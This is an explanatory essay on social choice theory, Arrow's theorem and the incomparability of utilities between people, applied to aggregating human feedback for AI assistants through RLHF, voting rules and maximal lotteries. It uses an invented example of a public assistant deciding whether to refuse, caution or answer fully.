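# Social choice and mechanism design for AI systems that serve people whose utilities cannot be compared

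## One AI system and many people with different preferences

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Mechanism design, a related branch of economics, studies how to build such rules when people may benefit from hiding what they want. Scholars developed both with elections, taxes, auctions and public works in mind. Both now also apply to artificial intelligence, since one AI system may serve millions of people who disagree about how it should behave, and its developers still have to choose some behaviour.

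In this invented example, a hundred citizens share a public AI assistant, and someone asks it about a risky but legal activity, such as climbing alone without ropes. The assistant can refuse (R), answer with a caution (C) or answer in full (F). The citizens fall into three groups according to their preferences among these options. The numbers below are utilities, which measure how well each option suits a citizen, with 1 for the best and 0 for the worst.

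| Citizens | Refuse (R) | Caution (C) | Full answer (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

### What the numbers mean

The *options* are refusing (R), cautioning (C) and answering in full (F). Each citizen has a *ranking* of them: R, C, F for the 45; F, C, R for the 35; and C, F, R for the 20. The list of all hundred rankings, or all hundred sets of utilities, is a *profile*. A rule for collective choice takes a profile as its input.

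*Ordinal* utilities record only the order in which a person ranks the options. If the figures 1, 0.2 and 0 for the 45 are ordinal, either 1, 0.9 and 0 or 300, 7 and −2 would represent the same preferences. *Cardinal* utilities also record relative strength of preference. If the figures are cardinal, 0.2 means that these citizens consider the caution only slightly better than the full answer and much worse than refusal, whereas 0.9 would mean that they consider it almost as good as refusal.

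The difference affects choices that involve risk. Suppose the operators propose to toss a coin between refusing and answering in full. A citizen from the 45 values the toss at 0.5, so she would prefer it to a caution worth 0.2 but not to one worth 0.9, even though she ranks the three responses in the same order in both cases.

An observer could also use choices of this kind to get the 0.2 in the first place. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested the method in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944, made it standard. Their simplest illustration concerns a man who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. He chooses between a cup of coffee and a glass that is equally likely to hold tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, coffee is closer to tea than to milk on his scale.

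Varying the odds turns this into a measurement. A citizen from the 45 chooses between a caution for certain and a lottery that yields refusal with probability *p* and a full answer otherwise. She takes the lottery when *p* is close to 1 and the caution when *p* is close to 0, and at some value in between she is indifferent. If that value is *p* = 0.2, the caution lies a fifth of the way up her scale from full answer to refusal. Setting F = 0 and R = 1 gives C = 0.2. Setting F = 10 and R = 60 gives C = 20, which represents the same preferences in different units.

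Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes Y at least as much as X, and Z at least as much as Y, she likes Z at least as much as X.
- Continuity: for any three prospects in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
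- Independence: mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not reverse her preference between them.

Such a person acts as if she maximised expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. Her choices determine her utilities except for the zero and the unit. *Rescaling* them, which means multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, does not change her choices. Temperature also had an arbitrary zero and unit before physicists found an absolute zero, a parallel that von Neumann and Morgenstern drew.

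Real people do not always choose as if they were maximising expected utility. In a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. No set of utilities yields both choices, because the second pair of lotteries is the first pair with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option. The utilities in the earlier example are to that extent idealised, since they describe citizens whose choices under risk are consistent. Adding up utilities is a problem even for those citizens.

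### The scale decides the winner

An obvious rule is to add up everyone's utilities for each option, which gives its *utilitarian total*, and pick the option with the largest total. Refusal gets 45. The full answer gets 35 from its supporters and 20 × 0.4 = 8 from the group that likes a caution best, for a total of 43. The caution gets 9 + 7 + 20 = 36. Under this rule, the assistant should refuse.

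Now rescale one group at a time.

| Scale | R | C | F | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 45 | 36 | 43 | R |
| Utilities of the 35 doubled | 45 | 43 | 78 | F |
| Utilities of the 20 tripled | 45 | 76 | 59 | C |

Every citizen would make the same choices in all three rows. For example, a member of the 35 whose utilities have become 2, 0.4 and 0 still finds a caution exactly as good as a one-in-five chance of a full answer and a four-in-five chance of a refusal. Yet multiplying the utilities of the 35 by just 1.06 is enough to change the winner from R to F. Adding a constant to somebody's utilities doesn't change the winner, since it changes all three totals equally. The winner under a rule that sums utilities therefore depends on their units, which people's choices don't reveal.

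Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they were dealing with utilities as one person experiences them, and that nothing followed about comparing different individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who rank three holiday destinations the same way and have the same attitude to lotteries among them. For one person the destinations may range from living hell to a dream come true, and for the other from bad to quite bad. Its entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses school grades instead. A utility of 10 for Alice need not equal a utility of 10 for Bob, just as an A in differential equations need not equal an A in basket weaving.

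Scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1, as the first table does, involves an *interpersonal comparison*, a judgement that sets one person's utility level, gain or loss against another's, though it looks neutral. It assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally for all hundred citizens. Perhaps the 45 feel only a mild distaste for full answers, while some of the 20 have lost friends in climbing accidents. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether any evidence could justify one such comparison over another.

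### Rule, information and honesty

The example combines three separate problems. The first is which rule should combine the preferences. Refusal has the highest total on the scale of the first table, but a rule that gives priority to the worst-off citizen would select the caution, which leaves nobody below 0.2. Using only rankings does not solve the problem either, because Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options from people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions without making one person a dictator.

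The information available to the rule is a separate matter. The assistant's operators might have only each person's ranking of the options, or they might have cardinal utilities, with each person's on a private scale. They might also have comparisons between people, if someone is prepared to supply and defend them. Computing a utilitarian total requires comparing one person's units of utility with another's. An operator who computes it without such comparisons is using a convention in their place, knowingly or not.

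People may also misreport their utilities. A *mechanism* is a rule that maps people's reports to an outcome, and sometimes to payments. It is *strategyproof* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. Adding up reported utilities is not strategyproof, even if the operators require a scale from 0 to 1 so that nobody can simply double her numbers. Suppose four of the 20 report 1 for the full answer instead of 0.4. Its total rises from 43 to 45.4 and overtakes refusal, so those four get an option they value at 0.4 instead of one they value at 0. If the totals were closer, a single citizen could change the outcome this way.

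Honest reports may still leave people's utilities incomparable. Even if a mechanism drew a true ranking from all hundred citizens, the operators would still not know how the gains of the 35 compare with the losses of the 45.

### How an assistant learns from human feedback

Developers of language models meet these problems in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those examples. The contractors then compared several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. The reward model gives every output a single score. Finally, the researchers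 used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those it gave before this step.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). These methods still fit one model to everybody's judgements.

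The scores usually come from the *Bradley-Terry model*, which takes the chance that an *annotator* (a person whose judgements go into training) prefers output *y* to output *z* to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))),

where *r* is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and the chance approaches certainty as the gap widens. Training picks the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out, this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That is reasonable when they are checking whether a summary matches its source. It is much less so for the public assistant.

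Suppose the assistant's developers draw annotators at random from the hundred citizens and show them a full answer beside a refusal. Fifty-five per cent will pick the full answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to that pair alone sets the two scores about 0.2 apart (the logarithm of 55/45). The same data would come from a population in which everyone was nearly indifferent and chose the full answer 55 per cent of the time. But none of these citizens is close to indifferent, and 80 of the hundred put the two options at opposite ends of their scale. The reward model still has to favour one option, and reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant towards it. Halpern and colleagues argue that when people really disagree, fitting a reward is a way of aggregating preferences and not only estimation, and that in the idealised case it behaves like an eighteenth-century voting rule.

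Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT had learned mostly the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers themselves, not "human values" in any broader sense. Contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had learned more than the quirks of the people who trained it. This test was preliminary, though, and the paper left open how such models perform on inputs where people disagree about the right behaviour.

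### The case put to the field

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued that machine learning researchers should use social choice theory to handle differences in human feedback. Their position paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and drew on a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. They asked which people get to judge a model's outputs, by what criteria, how developers combine the judgements, and how the judgements relate to what people actually prefer. They argued that answering these questions explicitly would probably lead to fairer systems, more accurate feedback on questions of fact and wider public acceptance. The paper proposes a research agenda and contains no experiments testing these claims.

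In constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a written list of principles, but somebody still has to choose the list, and people disagree about principles too. Social choice theory does not provide a single way to resolve such disagreements. Conitzer and colleagues give an example of 23 voters' preferences for which three well-known voting methods pick three different winners.

Even the list of options is less obvious for a language model than for the public assistant, whose options were R, C and F. The options might be the few responses that an annotator sees, every possible response, or probability distributions over responses. Distributions have some appeal on controversial questions, where any one answer leaves something out. With a distribution, the assistant could refuse some of the time and answer with a caution the rest of the time.

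The paper also discusses dishonest feedback. Suppose three evaluators rate a response from 0 to 10, and the system uses the average. One of them thinks the response deserves a 3 and expects the other two to each give it a 6. An honest 3 would make the average 5, but a strategic 0 would lower it to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. If the system uses the median, the result is 6 whether she gives a 3 or a 0. The median is strategyproof here, provided that each evaluator cares only about how close the final rating is to the one she thinks the response deserves.

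By 2026, the view of AI alignment as preference aggregation was common enough that surveys started from it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls modern alignment pipelines "at their core, preference aggregation systems" and lists strategic behaviour in feedback as a separate theme.

One proposal in the 2024 paper is to add an explicit aggregation step to RLHF. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. Another version trains a model to predict the rating that each kind of person would give, then combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample into one social rating. Merging rankings doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's. Adding ratings brings back the problem with the totals, because the developers of the public assistant would have to explain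 why an 8 from one citizen counts as much as an 8 from another.

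## Combining rankings by vote, and Arrow's theorem

The operators of the public assistant could avoid the problem of units by asking each citizen only for a ranking and then holding a vote. The 45 would submit R, C, F, the 35 would submit F, C, R, and the 20 would submit C, F, R. The result still depends on how the operators count the rankings.

Under *plurality rule*, the option with the most first places wins. R wins with 45, against 35 for F and 20 for C, so the assistant refuses. Instant runoff voting, which Americans call ranked-choice voting, removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to their next choice. C is removed, its 20 ballots go to F, and F beats R by 55 to 45.

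The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France, gives points for every position. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0. C gets 45 + 35 + 40 = 120 points, while R and F get 90 each, so the assistant answers with a caution. The *Borda score* also measures the average share of citizens who prefer an option to each of the others. For C, 55 per cent prefer it to R and 65 per cent prefer it to F, an average of 60, while R and F average 45. C does well with only 20 first places because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding options that are broadly acceptable, and they note the common complaint that bland options then beat distinctive ones.

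*Pairwise majority* compares each pair of options by majority vote. C beats R by 55 to 45 and F by 65 to 35, and F beats R by 55 to 45. C is therefore the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in pairwise votes, named after Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet. The majority ranking is C, F, R, the reverse of the plurality ranking from the same hundred ballots.

### Majority cycles and maximal lotteries

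Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three citizens rank the options as follows:

1. R, C, F
2. C, F, R
3. F, R, C

R beats C by two votes to one, C beats F by two to one, and F beats R by two to one. Condorcet published this paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle, in 1785. Whoever sets the order of voting can get any of the three options chosen. If the group votes between R and C first, and then between the winner and F, it ends up with F. If it votes between C and F first, and then between the winner and R, it ends up with R.

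The hundred citizens would produce such a cycle if one group changed its ranking. Suppose the 35 decide a lecture about safety is more annoying than a refusal, and change their ranking to F, R, C. R now beats C by 80 to 20, C still beats F by 65 to 35, and F still beats R by 55 to 45.

One way to avoid this problem is to choose at random. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option. A player's payoff is her majority margin, which is the number of voters who prefer her option to her opponent's minus the number who prefer the opponent's. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that a player who uses them to pick an option never loses on average, whatever her opponent names. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Germain Kreweras described such lotteries in 1965, Peter Fishburn studied them independently in 1984, and linear programming finds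 them efficiently.

In the three-citizen example, let *r*, *c* and *f* be the lottery's probabilities of choosing R, C and F. Each majority wins by one vote, so the lottery's average payoff is *f* − *c* against R, *r* − *f* against C and *c* − *r* against F. None of these payoffs can be negative, and they add up to zero, so all three are zero and each option gets a probability of one third.

The margins are less even in the cycle among the hundred, at 60 for R over C, 30 for C over F and 10 for F over R. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the assistant would refuse 30 per cent of the time, caution 10 per cent of the time and answer in full 60 per cent of the time. With the original rankings, it would always caution, because a maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. There is rarely more than one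 maximal lottery, and *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that there is always exactly one when the number of voters is odd and their rankings have no ties.

### Arrow's theorem

Borda, Condorcet and their successors took particular voting methods and studied their properties. Arrow, still a graduate student, started from properties and asked which methods have them. His methods take a profile of rankings and return a social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

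- Unrestricted preferences: the method works for every possible profile of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a transitive ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the social ranking places it higher.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
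- No dictator: there is no person whose every strict preference automatically becomes society's.

Arrow proved that with three or more options and a finite number of people, no method meets all five.

Pairwise majority meets every condition except social ordering, while plurality and the Borda count violate independence. Under plurality, if the 20 moved C from first place to last, F would have 55 first places and would overtake R, although nobody had changed how they rank R against F. Under the Borda count, R and F are tied at 90 points, but if one of the 45 moved C to last place, F would lead by 91 to 90.

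To see why every other method must also fail, suppose a method meets the first four conditions and a group G prevails against everyone else on one pair. Everyone in G ranks R above C, everyone else ranks C above R, and the social ranking has R above C. By independence, the social ranking must have R above C in every profile where people divide the same way over R and C.

G's influence also extends to other pairs. Suppose the members of G rank R, C, F, while everyone else puts C first and ranks R and F in either order. Society ranks R above C because G prevails on that pair, and C above F because everyone does. By transitivity, it ranks R above F. By independence, this result depends only on how people rank R and F, and those outside G could have ranked those two either way. So society ranks R above F whenever all of G's members do, whatever the others think. Repeating the argument with the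 options in other roles shows that G is *decisive*, meaning that society ranks one option above another whenever all of G's members do.

Everybody together is decisive, by unanimity. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into A and B, and consider this profile:

| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | R, C, F |
| B | C, F, R |
| Everyone else, if anyone | F, R, C |

A and B together are decisive and both rank C above F, so society does as well. If society ranks R above F, then A has prevailed against everyone else, since all the others rank F above R. By the previous step, A is then decisive over every pair. If society does not rank R above F, then it ranks C above F and F at least as high as R, so it must rank C above R. Only B ranks C above R, so B is decisive. In both cases a smaller group is decisive, and it can be split again until one decisive person remains, who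 is a dictator.

### Giving up one condition at a time

Arrow's theorem applies only when there are at least three options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that with two options, majority rule is the only method that treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes in support. If the assistant could only refuse or answer in full, majority rule would have it answer in full, by 55 votes to 45.

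Arrow wanted a method to handle every profile because people usually choose the method before they know the preferences. He accepted a narrower range of profiles where the facts rule some preferences out. The original citizens' rankings all fit a line running from R through C to F, so nobody ranks C, the middle option, last. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule cannot cycle when an odd number of voters have them. His result no longer applies once the 35 start to rank the caution last.

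In 1954 James Buchanan objected to the demand for a transitive social ranking, asking why a group should have the rationality of a person. Arrow replied in his second edition that transitivity keeps the final choice from depending on the path to it, as the three citizens' choice did. Transitive strict preferences are enough to ensure this, even if ties are not transitive. Allan Gibbard showed, however, that the only methods this weaker requirement adds are oligarchies, in which society strictly prefers one option to another when all the oligarchs do, and never against the strict preference of any oligarch. If all hundred citizens are oligarchs, R, C and F are tied, because ranking any one of them above another would go against at least one citizen's strict preference.

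If unanimity were not required, the operators could impose a fixed ranking of their own. It would meet the other four conditions, and it would not count as dictatorship in Arrow's sense because the operators are not among the hundred. Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to unanimity. Amartya Sen gave a stronger reason to object in 1970, when he proved that unanimity and unrestricted preferences together conflict with giving each person the final say on even a few personal matters.

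Dropping the ban on dictators would let one citizen's ranking settle everything. The word "dictator" can mislead when preferences are restricted. The encyclopedia gives the example of a committee of three in which one member always copies whoever sits closest. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, so he is technically a dictator, even though he only follows another member. With unrestricted preferences, a dictator gets his way even when the other ninety-nine citizens disagree.

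A more practical alternative is to choose a winner without ranking the other options. The operators need only one response, and any of the methods above will supply one if the list of options never changes and the method includes a rule for breaking ties and cycles. But the list may change, and removing a losing option can change the winner. Plurality picks R from the three options, but if a new law forbids full answers, C beats R by 55 to 45. No method that follows the majority on two options and always names a single winner can avoid this problem. For the three citizens in the cycle, whichever option the method picks would lose to one of the others if the third were removed.

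Maximal lotteries avoid part of the problem, since removing an option with zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), which applies voting methods to comparing AI agents, reports that maximal lotteries are the only method that combines population consistency (if two separate electorates choose the same lottery, so does their union) with composition consistency, a strong form of immunity to near-duplicate options. However, they leave the choice to chance whenever majorities cycle.

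### Weakening independence

Most of the argument over Arrow's conditions has concerned independence. Arrow defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the vote, writing that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what people thought of the dead candidate. Critics answered that this is a different situation, because no voter's ranking has changed, whereas independence compares profiles in which rankings differ. Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that the condition also excludes voters' opinions of options nobody would call irrelevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, it makes the social ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush independent of voters' opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

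Ian Little had already made a more radical objection in 1952. He argued that if tastes change, there is a new social order, which need not be related to the old one. This argument is easier to accept for a single decision than for an assistant whose operators must choose a voting method before they see the ballots.

Some scholars therefore keep part of the condition. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combined a weaker version of it with five common requirements and arrived at a single method, Split Cycle, for deciding which candidates defeat which. Split Cycle disregards the win with the smallest margin in each majority cycle. In the cycle among the hundred citizens, the smallest win is F's over R, so R is undefeated, although the maximal lottery gives R only a 30 per cent chance.

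Eric Maskin proposed a weaker independence condition that leads to the Borda count. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2024), he argues that the best reason for independence is to prevent spoilers, such as C in the plurality vote, which takes first places from F and lets R win. He considers the full condition stricter than that purpose requires, because it also discards evidence about strength of preference. His version lets the social ranking of two options depend on how each person ranks them and on how many other options she places between them.

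The number of options a citizen ranks between two others is evidence of the gap in her utility between those two. Suppose an observer knows nothing about the options and treats a citizen's three utilities as equally likely to belong to them in any order. If she ranks R, C, F, the gap between R and F runs from her highest utility to her lowest, but if she ranks R, F, C, it runs only from her highest to her middle one. So the observer should expect a larger gap in the first case. Plurality still fails the modified condition, because the social ranking of R and F changes when the 20 move C from first place to last, even though C is never between R and F.

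Maskin then adds conditions that nearly all familiar voting methods meet. Besides handling every profile, a method must:

- treat voters alike and options alike;
- respond positively when an option gains support;
- avoid sudden jumps (continuity);
- satisfy ranking consistency: if several separate groups each arrive at the same strict social ranking, its top option also comes top for all of them combined.

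The Borda count is the only method that meets all of these conditions along with modified independence. Maskin's proof treats the electorate as a continuum. Barokas and Nitzan (*Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, 2025) extended the result to finitely many voters, replacing continuity with a new condition. Gendler (*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, 2024) showed that the extra conditions matter by constructing methods for three options that meet modified independence and most of the other conditions but are far from the Borda count. Maskin uses one of Gendler's methods to show that his theorem fails without ranking consistency.

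The result also reintroduces interpersonal comparisons. Maskin points out that under the Borda count, one person who ranks R two places above F exactly cancels two people who rank F one place above R. None of his conditions includes such a comparison, but together they imply it. For the hundred citizens, the Borda count amounts to a utilitarian total that assumes everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1 and everyone's middle option is worth 0.5. This gives C a total of 60 and R and F 45 each. But on the scale used in the first section, 80 citizens put C at 0.2, so C has the lowest total of the three, at 36. The observer's inference about gaps holds on average over all the options a person might face, but it can be badly wrong about one group on one question.

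Even under modified independence, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins. Suppose the operators add a slightly clumsier wording of the full answer, F′, and every citizen ranks it just below F. With four options, the points run from 3 to 0. C gets 90 + 35 + 60 = 185, but F gets 45 + 105 + 40 = 190 and wins. Nobody's ranking of R, C and F has changed, and C still beats F head to head by 65 to 35. A language model can produce any number of such rewordings, which is why Halpern and colleagues consider near-duplicates a particular danger for methods like Borda's.

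### Why Arrow left out strength of preference

Arrow deliberately excluded strength of preference. Even if someone could measure how strongly each citizen preferred one response to another, he saw no way to say how strong one citizen's preference must be to outweigh another's opposite preference, so the measurements would have no use. Adding one person's utility to another's, he wrote, "seems to make no sense". Sen later confirmed part of this view by showing that the impossibility remains even if people supply cardinal utilities, provided nobody can compare them between people, as *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) explains.

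Maskin thinks Arrow's independence condition is too strong, but he agrees with Arrow that a voting method should take only rankings as input. An observer can test whether someone prefers A to B by offering them the choice. The nearest equivalent test for strength of preference is to offer a choice among lotteries, which reveals attitudes to risk. Maskin doubts that attitudes to risk are the same as strength of preference, or that they should matter in a decision that involves no risk. If a method counted strength of preference, people would also have a reason to exaggerate theirs, even with only two options.

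Other critics rejected the restriction itself. Sen argued that Arrow was looking for a reasonable social ranking with too little information about utility. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, Roberts (2006) describes this diagnosis as now commonplace. Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that interpersonal comparisons are legitimate even in voting theory, and that a voting method should be judged by the utility of its outcomes.

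Paul Samuelson attacked a related requirement, neutrality, under which a method must treat two pairs of options alike if people's preferences over them form the same pattern. The encyclopedia gives an example close to his, in which Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and Paul favors a transfer of money from Peter to him while Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Peter were poor and Paul rich, so a neutral method that approves the transfer in the first case must also approve it in the second. Arrow's own conditions do not include neutrality, but pairwise majority satisfies it and therefore treats the two transfers alike.

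## Whether one person's utility can be compared with another's

The transfer between Peter and Paul seems fairer when Paul is the poor one, mostly because people assume that money does more for someone who has little of it. That assumption is an interpersonal comparison. Economists have rejected such comparisons on three grounds, which are easy to confuse:

- Meaning: the statement that Paul gains more than Peter loses is neither true nor false, because there is nothing for it to describe.
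- Evidence: the statement is true or false, but no observation can settle which.
- Value: the statement expresses a view about how much Peter and Paul ought to count, and doesn't describe either of them.

Someone who believes only that we lack evidence for comparing people's utilities can still guess how they compare and act on the guess. Someone who believes that such comparisons are value judgments can use them in politics, but can't present them as findings of economics. If the comparisons are meaningless, a guess about them can't be right or wrong.

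### What Robbins and Arrow claimed

In 1932 Lionel Robbins, an economist at the London School of Economics, wrote that introspection does not let one person measure what is going on in another's mind, and that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". According to *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010), he concluded that such comparisons were "purely normative" and had no scientific content, though he thought normative analysis had an important role in economics.

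A lack of evidence for comparing people's utilities doesn't by itself make the comparison a value judgement. Nobody knows how many fish are in the sea, but the number isn't a value judgement. Robbins's case is stronger for people who compare anyway, since they must base their answer on something other than evidence. He returned to the subject in 1938, in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, with the story of a Brahmin who rejected Bentham's utilitarianism because he considered himself ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he saw no way to prove him wrong scientifically.

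Mises Wire, a publication of an institute devoted to the Austrian school of economics, points out that Robbins did not claim in his 1938 comment that comparisons are meaningless, although some later writers credit him with this stronger claim. He was still very influential, and *Values in Economic Science* describes the removal of interpersonal comparisons as a central innovation of the "New Welfare Economics" that emerged in 1939. Not all economists gave up comparisons. Drakopoulos (1989), in *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, distinguishes economists who agreed that comparisons were normative but still based policy on them from others who considered them part of scientific economics.

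Arrow did make the claim about meaning, adopting the view in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) makes this idea precise by counting a comparison as meaningful only if it stays true under every change of scale consistent with the evidence. If the evidence consists only of choices, no comparison between people is meaningful in this sense. In the table of the hundred citizens, a switch from refusal to a full answer gives each of the 35 exactly as much utility as it takes from each of the 45. Doubling the utility numbers assigned to the 35 makes that false, although nobody's choices have changed.

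This result concerns only what the utility numbers record, and there may be facts about utility that they leave out. Suppose two thermometers with unmarked units read 20 in one room and 60 in another. The readings don't show which room is warmer, but one may well be. A sceptic can reply that carrying one thermometer into the other room would settle the question, and that no similar test exists for feelings in different minds. The dispute is then again about what evidence could support a comparison.

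### Who is better off, and who gains more

Comparing people's utilities can mean comparing *levels*, to determine who is better off, or *differences*, to determine who gains or loses more. Suppose a hospital can treat either Anna, who has been in severe pain for years, or Ben, who is healthy apart from an injured knee. Anna is worse off, but if the treatment would barely ease her pain and would let Ben run again, Ben may gain more from it.

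Comparing levels could mean judging whether one of the 45 citizens who get full answers is worse off than one of the 35 who get refusals. Comparing differences could mean judging whether full answers help the first citizen more than they harm the second. A utilitarian total requires only comparisons of differences, while a rule that favours the worst-off requires comparisons of levels. List adds a less familiar kind of comparison, based only on whether a person is above or below a zero line, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

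People also disagree about what they are comparing. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou, in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), warned against using "utility" to mean both satisfaction and the strength of a desire, because fulfilling a strong desire may bring little satisfaction. A citizen may badly want a full answer about climbing, then find it dull. Pivato also mentions a contented slave and a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. The slave may feel happier, but many people would deny that he is better off.

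One alternative is to compare something other than utility. List notes that incomes and access to education or health care are easy to compare, though these may not be what matters morally. Such measures usually have several parts, such as health, wealth, freedom and friendship, and somebody has to decide how much weight each part gets. Pivato cites Arrow's 1973 objection that this replaces the problem of comparing people with an equally difficult one. The same weights may suit one person's goals and be quite wrong for another's.

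### Inferring feelings from behaviour

The economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic argument that evidence can't settle comparisons of feeling. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it were more sensitive to everything in the same proportion. The more sensitive person would make the same choices as the less sensitive one, because her pleasures and pains would all be stronger by the same factor.

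In everyday life people judge how others feel from their faces, voices and words as well as their choices, and a laboratory could add heart rate or brain activity. List considers an ideal case in which an observer has a complete record of such signs, and finds that it still isn't enough to compare two people's feelings. Suppose two people grimace equally at a full answer. They may suffer equally, or one may suffer ten times as much but show a tenth as much of what she feels. Both accounts fit the record. To choose between them, the observer has to assume that feelings produce these signs at the same rate in everyone.

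John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, defended that assumption in 1955. He argued that if two people behave alike in every observable way, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis" that is inconsistent with sound scientific method. The philosopher Donald Davidson described the sceptic's alternative as the view that "there is no scientific reason to postulate anything at all".

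Harsanyi's argument is stronger for people who are alike. Assuming equal sensitivity is simpler than assuming that one person is a thousand times more sensitive, and researchers in other sciences prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data. But his argument covers people with similar preferences and reactions, and the hard cases involve people who differ. The 45 and the 35 have opposite preferences about refusals and full answers. To compare them, an observer must assume that a grimace at a refusal and a grimace at a full answer indicate equally strong feelings, even in people with different temperaments and upbringings.

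Pivato gives another argument against complete scepticism. People compare their present selves with past and future ones when they say they enjoy the piano more than they did as teenagers, or when they decide whether to try psychotherapy. These selves can differ greatly in personality and taste, so he concludes that people already compare different minds. The argument has some force, but people remember their own past experiences and have no such access to a stranger's.

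### Underdetermined or indeterminate

List calls comparisons between people's utilities *underdetermined* if rival theories about those utilities fit all the evidence equally well, and *indeterminate* if, in addition, no fact makes one of the theories correct. For example, observations so far don't settle how many fish are in the sea, but there is a correct number, so it is underdetermined without being indeterminate.

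List draws a parallel with the philosopher W. V. Quine's argument about translation. Suppose a speaker of an unknown language says "Gavagai!" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but with suitable changes elsewhere in the dictionary it might also mean "undetached rabbit part". Quine held that the speaker's behaviour could not decide between the two translations, and that there was no further fact to find. People still translate foreign languages by using conventions and choosing the simpler dictionary. List argues that they can compare utilities in much the same way, even if comparisons turn out to be indeterminate.

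One way to compare people's utilities is to adopt Harsanyi's assumption as a rule of method, without claiming that it is true. Another is to choose two reference conditions, such as severe deprivation and having everything one needs, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is worth the same to everybody. Each person's preferences between lotteries can then show where other outcomes lie between the two conditions.

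The operators of the public assistant could try this. Suppose the 45 place refusal a thousandth of the scale above a full answer, the 20 place a caution a thousandth above refusal, and the 35, who care more, place a full answer two thousandths above refusal. The operators would then have to double the utilities that the first table gives the 35, and the full answer would win.

The lotteries in this procedure provide evidence, but the reference scale is an assumption. A monk may gain much less than a gourmet from having everything he needs, yet the procedure treats their gains as equal. List allows the reference conditions to vary between people, which would help in this case. But someone would then have to decide which conditions in the monk's life match which conditions in the gourmet's, and that decision is itself an interpersonal comparison.

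### Preferences about being someone else

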